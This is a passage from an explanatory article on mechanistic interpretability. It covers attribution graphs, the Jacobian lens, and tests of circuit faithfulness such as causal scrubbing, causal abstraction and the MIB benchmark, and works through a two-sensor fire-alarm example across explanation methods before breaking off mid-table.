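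The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with this transcoder to get a replacement model. For a given prompt, they copied the attention weights from the original run and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original, so the replacement model reproduced the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

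With the attention weights fixed, a program can calculate one feature's influence on another by multiplying and adding. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a combined weight of 0.3 on a later feature, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature's total. The program calculates every contribution and deletes the small ones. People then inspect the remaining features, name them and merge those that seem to mean the same thing.

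In the best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. These features and the Texas features both raise the logit of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a remembered association.

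To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features. The answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce California's capital.

The error terms are the most visible gap. They appear in the graph as unlabeled influences whose causes are not traced. Adding them guarantees exact agreement with the original model on the prompt, however much the transcoder fails to explain, so that agreement is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

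A second gap is that the graph shows what moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. This would be a serious omission in the Mary and John example, where the central step is that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention weights would include the result of that step without explaining it.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. The model may use different features to answer another question about capitals, so researchers have to compare many graphs before making a general claim. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among the successes. Human judgement also affects what a reader sees in a graph, because merging dozens of features under the word "Texas" makes the diagram clear but hides any differences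 between those features.

### Reading words from the middle layers

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and people still have to name their features. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that avoids both problems, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each layer, the lens estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

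A Jacobian is a table of gradients. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ estimates their typical effect on the final layer. The model's output weights then convert this estimate into a score for every token. Averaging over many prompts separates the activations' general tendency to make the model produce a word from their effects specific to one sentence.

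When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing anything else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

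The "ant" direction might have worked only because it contained some of the "6" direction. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

These word directions make up a small part of the activations but have a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each representation into a part made of word directions, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held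 the relevant word directions at their original values.

When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations made the model name French as the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The concept was readable in every task but a cause of the output in only some of them, so finding a word in the activations cannot replace an intervention.

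The lens also labels every direction with a token from the model's vocabulary, so no person has to invent a name. People still choose which words to swap and judge whether a list of words makes sense, and Gurnee and colleagues report that some lists don't. Each label is a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing readable.

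The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a few pieces of information available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the team developed its report partly in response to their queries. Anthropic was studying its own models, but others can try the lens on open ones. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example.

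By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, the lens gives only half of an explanation. It identifies intermediate values, such as "spider", and the swaps show that the model uses them. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, or which heads and MLP units computed "spider" from the mention of a web. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that pass these word directions from token to token. When they planted a concept in the activations and asked the model what it had detected, it named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% after they ablated those heads. These heads are some of the parts that transmit a concept, but they don't explain how the model computes it, and the parts that do so have yet to be found.

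## Tests of whether a circuit explanation is right

Swapping "spider" for "ant" tested one intermediate value. A circuit explanation contains many more claims, about which parts of a network produce the behavior, which hardly matter, and what each part computes. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, as Craven and Shavlik did to measure TREPAN's fidelity, cannot settle these claims, so researchers change values inside the network and check whether the explanation predicts the result. Sawant and Krejčí describe this test as the third step of a cycle, after splitting the network into parts and proposing a function for each. If the result differs from the prediction, researchers revise the explanation.

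Most published scores for circuits compare only the outputs of two networks, one of which the researchers have partly disabled. The stricter standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi also requires the intermediate steps to match.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. They wrote F for the average logit difference, with F(M) = 3.56 for the whole model M. To score the circuit C, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it.

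Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the full model's preference for the right name and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference. The test left the MLP layers intact, so the 87% is not due to the 26 heads alone.

A small gap can hide a missing half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for the same job, and either is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and measures

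incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If K is the one circuit the researcher found, removing K leaves nothing of C, but the model can still use the other circuit, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes such as the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then used a greedy search, picking heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as F(M). These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Removing some sets of heads evidently affects the model in ways that the circuit doesn't reproduce, and Wang and colleagues left this discrepancy for future work.

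Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's score compared with removing K alone. K is needed because a backup head may compensate when only one head is removed. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit that lacked the backup and negative name movers. It was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes showed that it was incomplete, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness could have settled for the worse explanation. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

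Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The circuit eliminates the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something real, though they concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without it.

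### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% depends on the values Wang and colleagues substituted for the heads they removed, because those values partly determine which task the circuit has to perform. The researchers used averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over the Mary-and-John sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, so heads that detect the repetition would have been less necessary to the circuit.

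Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole parts, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in their place: zeros, averages, noise or values from another input
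- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices about how to measure faithfulness. Varying those choices for published circuits, including the Mary-and-John circuit, often changed the scores significantly.

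Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. For example, Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head affects every later part that receives its output, while ablating a connection affects only one. Restoring the circuit's values in a run on the wrong prompt can also be too lenient a test, because information from the right prompt can reach the output through connections that the circuit omits. A score of 87% in one paper and 95% in another may therefore be no evidence of which circuit is better.

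### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' criteria test which heads matter, but not what each one computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), also from Redwood Research, tests both. It uses a hypothesis to work out which activations can be swapped without hurting the model's performance if the hypothesis is right. If a part represents only one fact about the input, its activation can be replaced with the one it has on any other input that shares this fact. If a part is irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input.

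Suppose a network takes three numbers and has to detect whether the first or the second exceeds 3. We hypothesize that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing tests this as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
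3. Replace B's activation in the same way, using an input whose second number exceeds 3.
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
5. Let D compute the output from these values.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the performance with that of the untouched network.

In a deeper network, the algorithm works back from the output and makes such replacements at every level. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses. For instance, A might respond to how far the first number exceeds 3.

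Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because calling a part irrelevant usually means that it carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network could run without it. An activation from another input keeps all the part's usual properties except its link to the current input, whereas zeros and averages also remove the activation's normal variation.

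A vague hypothesis can pass too easily. For example, one that treats the whole network as a single part that computes the right answer leaves hardly any harmful swaps to try. Redwood Research therefore recommends starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while monitoring the score. It refined an account of induction heads in a two-layer language model this way, and also tested an account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis.

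### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave performance unchanged. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already developed a test in which a swap should change the output in a specific way. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the explanation is a small causal model, with named variables and an equation for each. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The explanation is correct if corresponding interventions on the small model and the network give matching outputs. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), states this condition for every pair of inputs.

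Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, illustrate the test with the addition taught in school:

1. Write down the algorithm. To add 17 and 25, add the ones digits, and if they make 10 or more, carry 1 to the tens.
2. Choose a place in the network that might hold the carry, such as two directions in the residual stream.
3. Pick a second sum that has no carry, such as 30 + 47.
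4. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, but with the carry from the second sum. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32 instead of 42.
5. Run the network on 17 + 25, but copy the activations at the chosen place from its run on 30 + 47.
6. Check whether the network also answers 32, and repeat this for many pairs of sums.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree. The test is demanding because 32 is the wrong answer to 17 + 25, and a network that didn't use the chosen place would still output 42.

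Researchers seldom know where to look, so they often use distributed alignment search, a program that learns which directions give the highest accuracy. It did poorly on the carry, with accuracy no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B and 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that straight directions cannot capture. Only the first possibility would refute the algorithm, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Researchers also have to think of the algorithm first, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they may miss the structure that is there if they test the wrong hypotheses.

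The two tests are closely related. Geiger (2025) generalizes causal abstraction into a common language for describing activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

### Circuits in the MIB benchmark

MIB gives every method the same tasks, the same pairs of prompts and a hidden test set. Its tasks include the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method ranks all the connections in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. Each circuit gets a score of

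f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that does exactly as well as the model has f = 1. The benchmark then averages the distance between f and 1 over all sizes, which removes the researcher's freedom to report only the most flattering size.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a circuit they had specified, so they could check each ranking against that circuit. The score here is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

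| How the method ranks connections | Distance from GPT-2 small on Mary and John (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Gradient estimate, using averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, using other prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, using other prompts | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |

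Patching connections one by one takes too long in large models, so the gradient methods estimate the effects of patching each connection all at once. Using values from other prompts instead of averages cut the distance on GPT-2 small to about a tenth. Mueller and colleagues expected an improvement, since the benchmark also uses values from other prompts to score the circuits. But on the known circuit, averages did slightly better.

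Patching each connection in turn gave the shortest distance from GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain the poor recovery, and they had only one network with a known circuit. Even so, the results in the two columns conflict enough that a short distance is weak evidence of having found the real circuit.

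A circuit can also outperform the model it came from by leaving out parts such as the negative name movers. MIB has a separate score for circuits that perform well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports circuits from Gemma-2 that averaged more than three times the full model's score on the Mary-and-John task. Such circuits show which parts help but are poor accounts of what the full model does.

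The shared task invited other teams to improve on MIB's results. Combining the rankings of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed from helpful to harmful between samples. The second approach reached a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from a plain gradient estimate. Success on the most studied task may therefore not carry over to others.

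### Eighty-five circuits for one network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its outputs perfectly. On average, each of those circuits could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

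One neuron can have several readings, depending on which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if "on" means above 0.2, and AND if it means above 0.7. Either reading is acceptable if the later neurons have readings that fit it.

Causal abstraction did not single out an explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, although at most one can describe how the network computes its answer.

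They then repeated the experiment on many other small networks. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm, and none could be interpreted as a circuit in exactly one way. The number of explanations rose with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once. Language models are much larger but also perform many more tasks, so we can't predict from these results how many explanations they would have. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

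Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has one ideal explanation. Even if they are right, current tests may be unable to identify it. A completeness test, which damages the circuit and the network together, might reject some of the 85 circuits, because Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit alone. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a test based on interventions.

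### Patching a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues recount a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2023) that patching may activate dormant pathways, which give a false picture of the mechanism. This can happen when we patch a direction within a layer's activations and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, though a positive value would make later layers favour "Mary". The model finds the name without using either activation.

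Suppose we copy the diagonal direction, which mixes the two activations equally, from a "Mary" run with activations (1, 0) into a "John" run with activations (−1, 0). This adds 1 to both activations and gives (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, so the output shifts towards "Mary", as we would expect if this direction stored the name. But copying either activation alone, or both in full, would not have changed the output.

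Several researchers prefer patching to other kinds of ablation because it gives each part a value that occurs in a real run. The example shows that this is true of whole parts but not of directions within them, since the second activation is never 1 in ordinary text. Patching the whole layer as well would reveal the problem here, because the effect would disappear.

The warning applies to distributed alignment search because the method patches directions. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That seems right for someone who only wants to control the model, but in the example, successful control would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model normally finds the name.

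### Labels that are too broad

Most interventions test only whether a part affects the model's output, not whether its label is accurate. A feature called "Texas" might respond only to Texan cities, or only in questions about geography. The swap that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" could have worked in either case, because the prompt was a geography question about a Texan city. A stricter test, suggested by causal scrubbing, is to replace the feature's strength with its strength on other texts about Texas, such as a recipe for Texan chilli. If the model then stops answering "Austin", the label is too broad.

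Barez and colleagues list two related failures of sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, the autoencoder spreads one concept over several narrower features. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature already covers, so a "Texas" feature might not respond to "Dallas". The general label then covers inputs that don't activate the feature.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines

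MIB's other half tests how well different methods isolate a variable that researchers have named in advance, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For sparse autoencoders, a program learns which features to swap so that the model's outputs match those of the algorithm. It can make the same selection from the layer's ordinary activations, which MIB calls neurons. These are the average interchange accuracies for Gemma-2 2B:

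| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% | 64% |
| All activations in the layer | 44% | 48% |

Autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons across the benchmark, although researchers had introduced autoencoders because neurons seemed to be the wrong units. The program can select many neurons together, so the result doesn't show that single neurons have clear meanings. Mueller and colleagues also cite AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, on which autoencoders performed poorly compared with simple ways of steering a model's output.

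The test setup may partly explain why autoencoders did worse. Distributed alignment search learns its directions with the algorithm as a guide, so its better results are unsurprising. But the program selected neurons in the same way as autoencoder features, so the neurons had no such advantage. Mueller and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders and did not tune their methods exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

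A better reply is that the benchmark covers only variables that researchers already know. Researchers can use an autoencoder to find candidate concepts they hadn't thought to look for, whereas distributed alignment search requires them to name a variable first. This is a good reason to use autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but researchers still have to test those hypotheses by other means.

In the shared task, one team improved on MIB's results with methods that can also find curved representations. Such flexible methods may find variables that are missed when searching only for straight directions, but they may also make it easier to fit a wrong algorithm to a network, which would add to the problem that Méloux and colleagues described.

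### From complete accounts to useful ones

By late 2025, some researchers, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had turned away from the goal of fully reverse engineering models and preferred to judge their methods by how useful they were on set tasks. Barez and colleagues now treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research orientations. On a set task, researchers can clearly measure a method's success and compare it with a simple baseline, even when nobody can check the explanation itself. But usefulness cannot replace a test of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with an imagined system that helps users by highlighting random words.

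Some current tools also do badly when judged by usefulness. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. They asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools may still have given accurate information, since the transcript may already have contained everything the agents could use.

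Barez and colleagues list completeness and scale among the field's open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among its risks. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Sawant and Krejčí catalogued many tools in their review but did not assess the quality of the studies behind them.

Patching every connection in turn was already impractical for the largest model in MIB, which has eight billion parameters. Even a small increase in size can complicate a known circuit. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

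## One small model explained in every way

Researchers usually demonstrate each method on a different model, which makes the explanations hard to compare. A fire alarm with two sensors is simple enough to explain by hand with every method. Its inputs are smoke (A) and heat (B), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its output is 1, meaning the alarm sounds, only when both inputs are 1. The US patent *False alarm resistant fire detector with improved performance* describes a detector that works this way.

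### Rules and trees

Suppose the alarm is an expert system with one rule: if (1) there is smoke and (2) there is heat, then sound the alarm. The program checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails. At (0, 0), its trace reads "failed, clause 1" because there is no smoke. The wording follows the entry "RULE009 (failed, clause 1)", which Scott and colleagues show in MYCIN's history tree.

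If we swap the two conditions, the alarm behaves the same on every input, but the trace at (0, 0) now gives the lack of heat as the reason. Both traces are faithful, because each shows the check that the program made. Neither includes the other missing signal, because the program never checked for it. Someone who reads "no smoke" might think that smoke would have set off the alarm, but if we add smoke at (0, 0), the alarm stays off. At (1, 0), both versions give the lack of heat as the reason, because it is the only condition that fails.

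A decision tree also has to test one input first. If the four combinations of smoke and heat are equally common, the Gini impurity starts at 1 − (1/4)² − (3/4)² = 0.375. Testing for smoke creates a group without smoke, where the alarm is always silent (impurity 0), and a group with smoke, where it sounds half the time (impurity 0.5). The average impurity is then 0.25. Testing for heat gives the same average, so the training program picks the first test by column order or at random.

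At (0, 0), the path through the smoke-first tree is "no smoke", and the path through the heat-first tree is "no heat". At (1, 0), the smoke-first path is "smoke, no heat", while the heat-first path is "no heat". The smoke condition is redundant, because the alarm would have stayed silent without smoke too. Dropping it makes the trees agree at (1, 0), but neither path at (0, 0) can be shortened. The lack of smoke and the lack of heat are each enough to keep the alarm silent there, and each path shows only one of them.

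### Fitting a weighted sum

We can also fit a surrogate of the form c + aA + bB. If all four inputs count equally, the best value of a is the average effect of adding smoke. Smoke changes the output by 0 without heat and by 1 with heat, so a = 1/2, and by symmetry b = 1/2. The surrogate's average must match the alarm's average output of 1/4. Since A and B both average 1/2, c = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. The surrogate is

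−1/4 + A/2 + B/2.

To fit a local surrogate around (1, 1), we can weight inputs by their closeness to that point, as LIME does, here halving the weight for each changed signal. The two inputs with heat have a total weight of 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the two without heat have 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Smoke changes the output by 1 when there is heat and by 0 when there isn't, so its coefficient a is the share of the weight on inputs with heat, which is 2/3. By symmetry, the heat coefficient b is also 2/3. The weighted average output is 1 ÷ (9/4) = 4/9, so the intercept is c = 4/9 − (2/3)(2/3) − (2/3)(2/3) = −4/9.

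| Input | Alarm | Surrogate with equal weights | Weight near (1, 1) | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −4/9 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 8/9 |

R-squared measures how much of the variation in the output a surrogate reproduces. With equal weights, every error is 1/4 in size, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The squared distances of the alarm's output from its average add up to 3 × 1/16 + 9/16 = 3/4. R-squared is therefore 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3. For the local surrogate, the corresponding weighted totals are 1/9 and 5/9, so R-squared is 0.8.

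But if we count any score above 1/2 as an alarm, both surrogates match the alarm on all four inputs, a fidelity of 100%. The equal-weight surrogate's coefficients are still misleading, because they imply that smoke always adds 1/2, whereas smoke alone adds nothing.

The 2/3 and the 0.8 also depend on our decision to halve the weight for each changed signal. If each change multiplies the weight by r, the coefficients are 1/(1 + r) and R-squared is 2/(2 + r). As r approaches 0, the coefficients and R-squared approach 1, and the surrogate approaches A + B − 1, which is exactly right at (1, 1) and its two neighbours. The fit at (0, 0) gets worse, because the surrogate's output there approaches −1 and the correct output is 0.

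### Dividing the output with SHAP

SHAP averages a signal's effect over every order in which the signals can be added, and here there are two. We first fill in an unknown signal from the four equally likely combinations of smoke and heat. The two are independent in this set, so conditioning on the known signal doesn't change how we fill in the other. The average output is 1/4 if we know neither signal, 1/2 if we know only that one is present, and 0 if we know that one is absent.

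| Input | Effect of smoke if added first | Effect of smoke if added second | Attribution of smoke | Attribution of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

At (1, 0), the lack of heat lowers the average output by 1/4 if we add it first and by 1/2 if we add it second, so its attribution is the mean of these changes, −3/8. In every row, the two attributions add up to the output minus 1/4.

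SHAP treats the two missing signals at (0, 0) equally, which neither tree does. Adding smoke alone would not raise the output, though a reader could take smoke's score of −1/8 to mean that it would. At (1, 0), smoke gets a positive score even though the alarm is silent, because smoke makes an alarm more likely when heat is unknown.

If we instead compare each input with a room that has neither smoke nor heat, each signal is 0 until we add it. At (1, 1), the first signal we add changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so each gets 1/2. At (1, 0), the output is 0 at every step, so both attributions are 0 and the missing heat gets no blame.

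### Two networks for the same alarm

Now suppose the alarm is a neural network with one hidden unit, which uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative totals with zero. Network P outputs the value of its hidden unit, ReLU(A + B − 1). Network Q has the hidden unit ReLU(A − B) and outputs A minus that value.

| Input | Hidden unit in P | Output of P | Hidden unit in Q | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
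| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The hidden unit in P detects smoke with heat, while the one in Q detects smoke without heat. In Q, the smoke signal goes straight to the output, and the hidden unit cancels it when there is no heat.

P and Q agree on all four inputs, so they have the same surrogates and the same SHAP values, and either tree fits both. No method that only queries the models on these inputs can tell them apart. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, considers this a virtue. Its axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still treats the axiom as standard.

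*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point for networks with noisy units. It compares a network that contains loops with a simple chain that has the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay. However many times we set the input and read the output at that delay, we get no evidence about which network we have. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. P and Q have no noise, so one recording of the hidden unit at (1, 1) or (1, 0) tells them apart. At (0, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden unit is 0 in both models, so recording it doesn't help.

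### Changing the hidden unit

Setting the hidden unit to zero makes P output 0 for every input, while Q outputs A, as an ordinary smoke alarm would. If we tested only (1, 1), we would see P's output change but not Q's, and might conclude that the hidden unit in Q has no role in the task. We might conclude the same about P if we tested only (1, 0), where only Q's output changes.

Both hidden units average 1/4 over the four inputs, so under mean ablation P always outputs 1/4 and Q outputs A − 1/4. At (1, 1), Q's output drops from 1 to 3/4, so its hidden unit appears to matter a little there, although zeroing it had no effect.

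In activation patching, we copy the hidden value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on another input. That value is 1 in P and 0 in Q.

| Input of the run we change | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

If we used only (1, 0) as the contrast, the two networks would look the same. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ only in heat, and heat affects Q's output only through the hidden unit. Smoke also has a direct route to the output, so without smoke, the hidden value alone cannot set off the alarm.

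Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that patching finds only the parts that deal with the difference between the two inputs. They recommend small differences for exploring a network and a wide range of inputs for confirming a circuit.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose we patch the input signals one at a time. Copying smoke from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives (1, 0), and the alarm stays silent. The same happens with heat, so neither signal seems to matter. But copying either signal from (0, 0) into (1, 1) silences the alarm, so both seem necessary. The results would be reversed for an alarm that needs only one of the signals.

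### Inputs between 0 and 1

At (0.5, 0.5), P outputs ReLU(0) = 0 and Q outputs 0.5 − ReLU(0) = 0.5. We can therefore tell the networks apart by their outputs if we can feed them values their sensors never produce. If the sensors measured degrees of smoke and heat, P and Q would be different alarms.

Q outputs the smaller of any two numbers, A and B. A third network, R, does the same by computing B − ReLU(B − A). Their outputs always match, so no query can distinguish Q from R. Zeroing the hidden unit can, because Q then outputs A and R outputs B.

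Integrated gradients does use values between 0 and 1. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), P stays at 0 until halfway and then has a slope of 1 for each input, so the attributions are 1/2 each. For Q and R, A − B is 0 all along this line, where ReLU bends and has no gradient. Software usually sets the gradient there to 0. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to smoke in Q and to heat in R, although the two networks compute the same function. The axiom fails here because it depends on gradients that don't exist on this line.

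### What trained networks do

Networks trained on the same task can differ in how many hidden units carry the answer. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to detect every pair among 100 inputs, usually with three inputs on at a time. One theoretical design, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), uses units like the one in P, which turn on when at least two of their connected inputs are on. The trained networks found a different solution. Every unit read every input, with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any given pair, this creates four kinds of unit. With 0.05 added to each total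 and the other 98 inputs ignored, their values are:

| Input | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last columns, subtract the middle two and multiply the result by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which are the outputs of our alarm. But none of these units turns on only when both inputs are present, so a researcher looking for P's hidden unit among them would not find it.

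We could easily tell P from Q because we had written down both. With an unknown network, several candidates may pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found.

### Which question each method answered

| Method | Question | Answer for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
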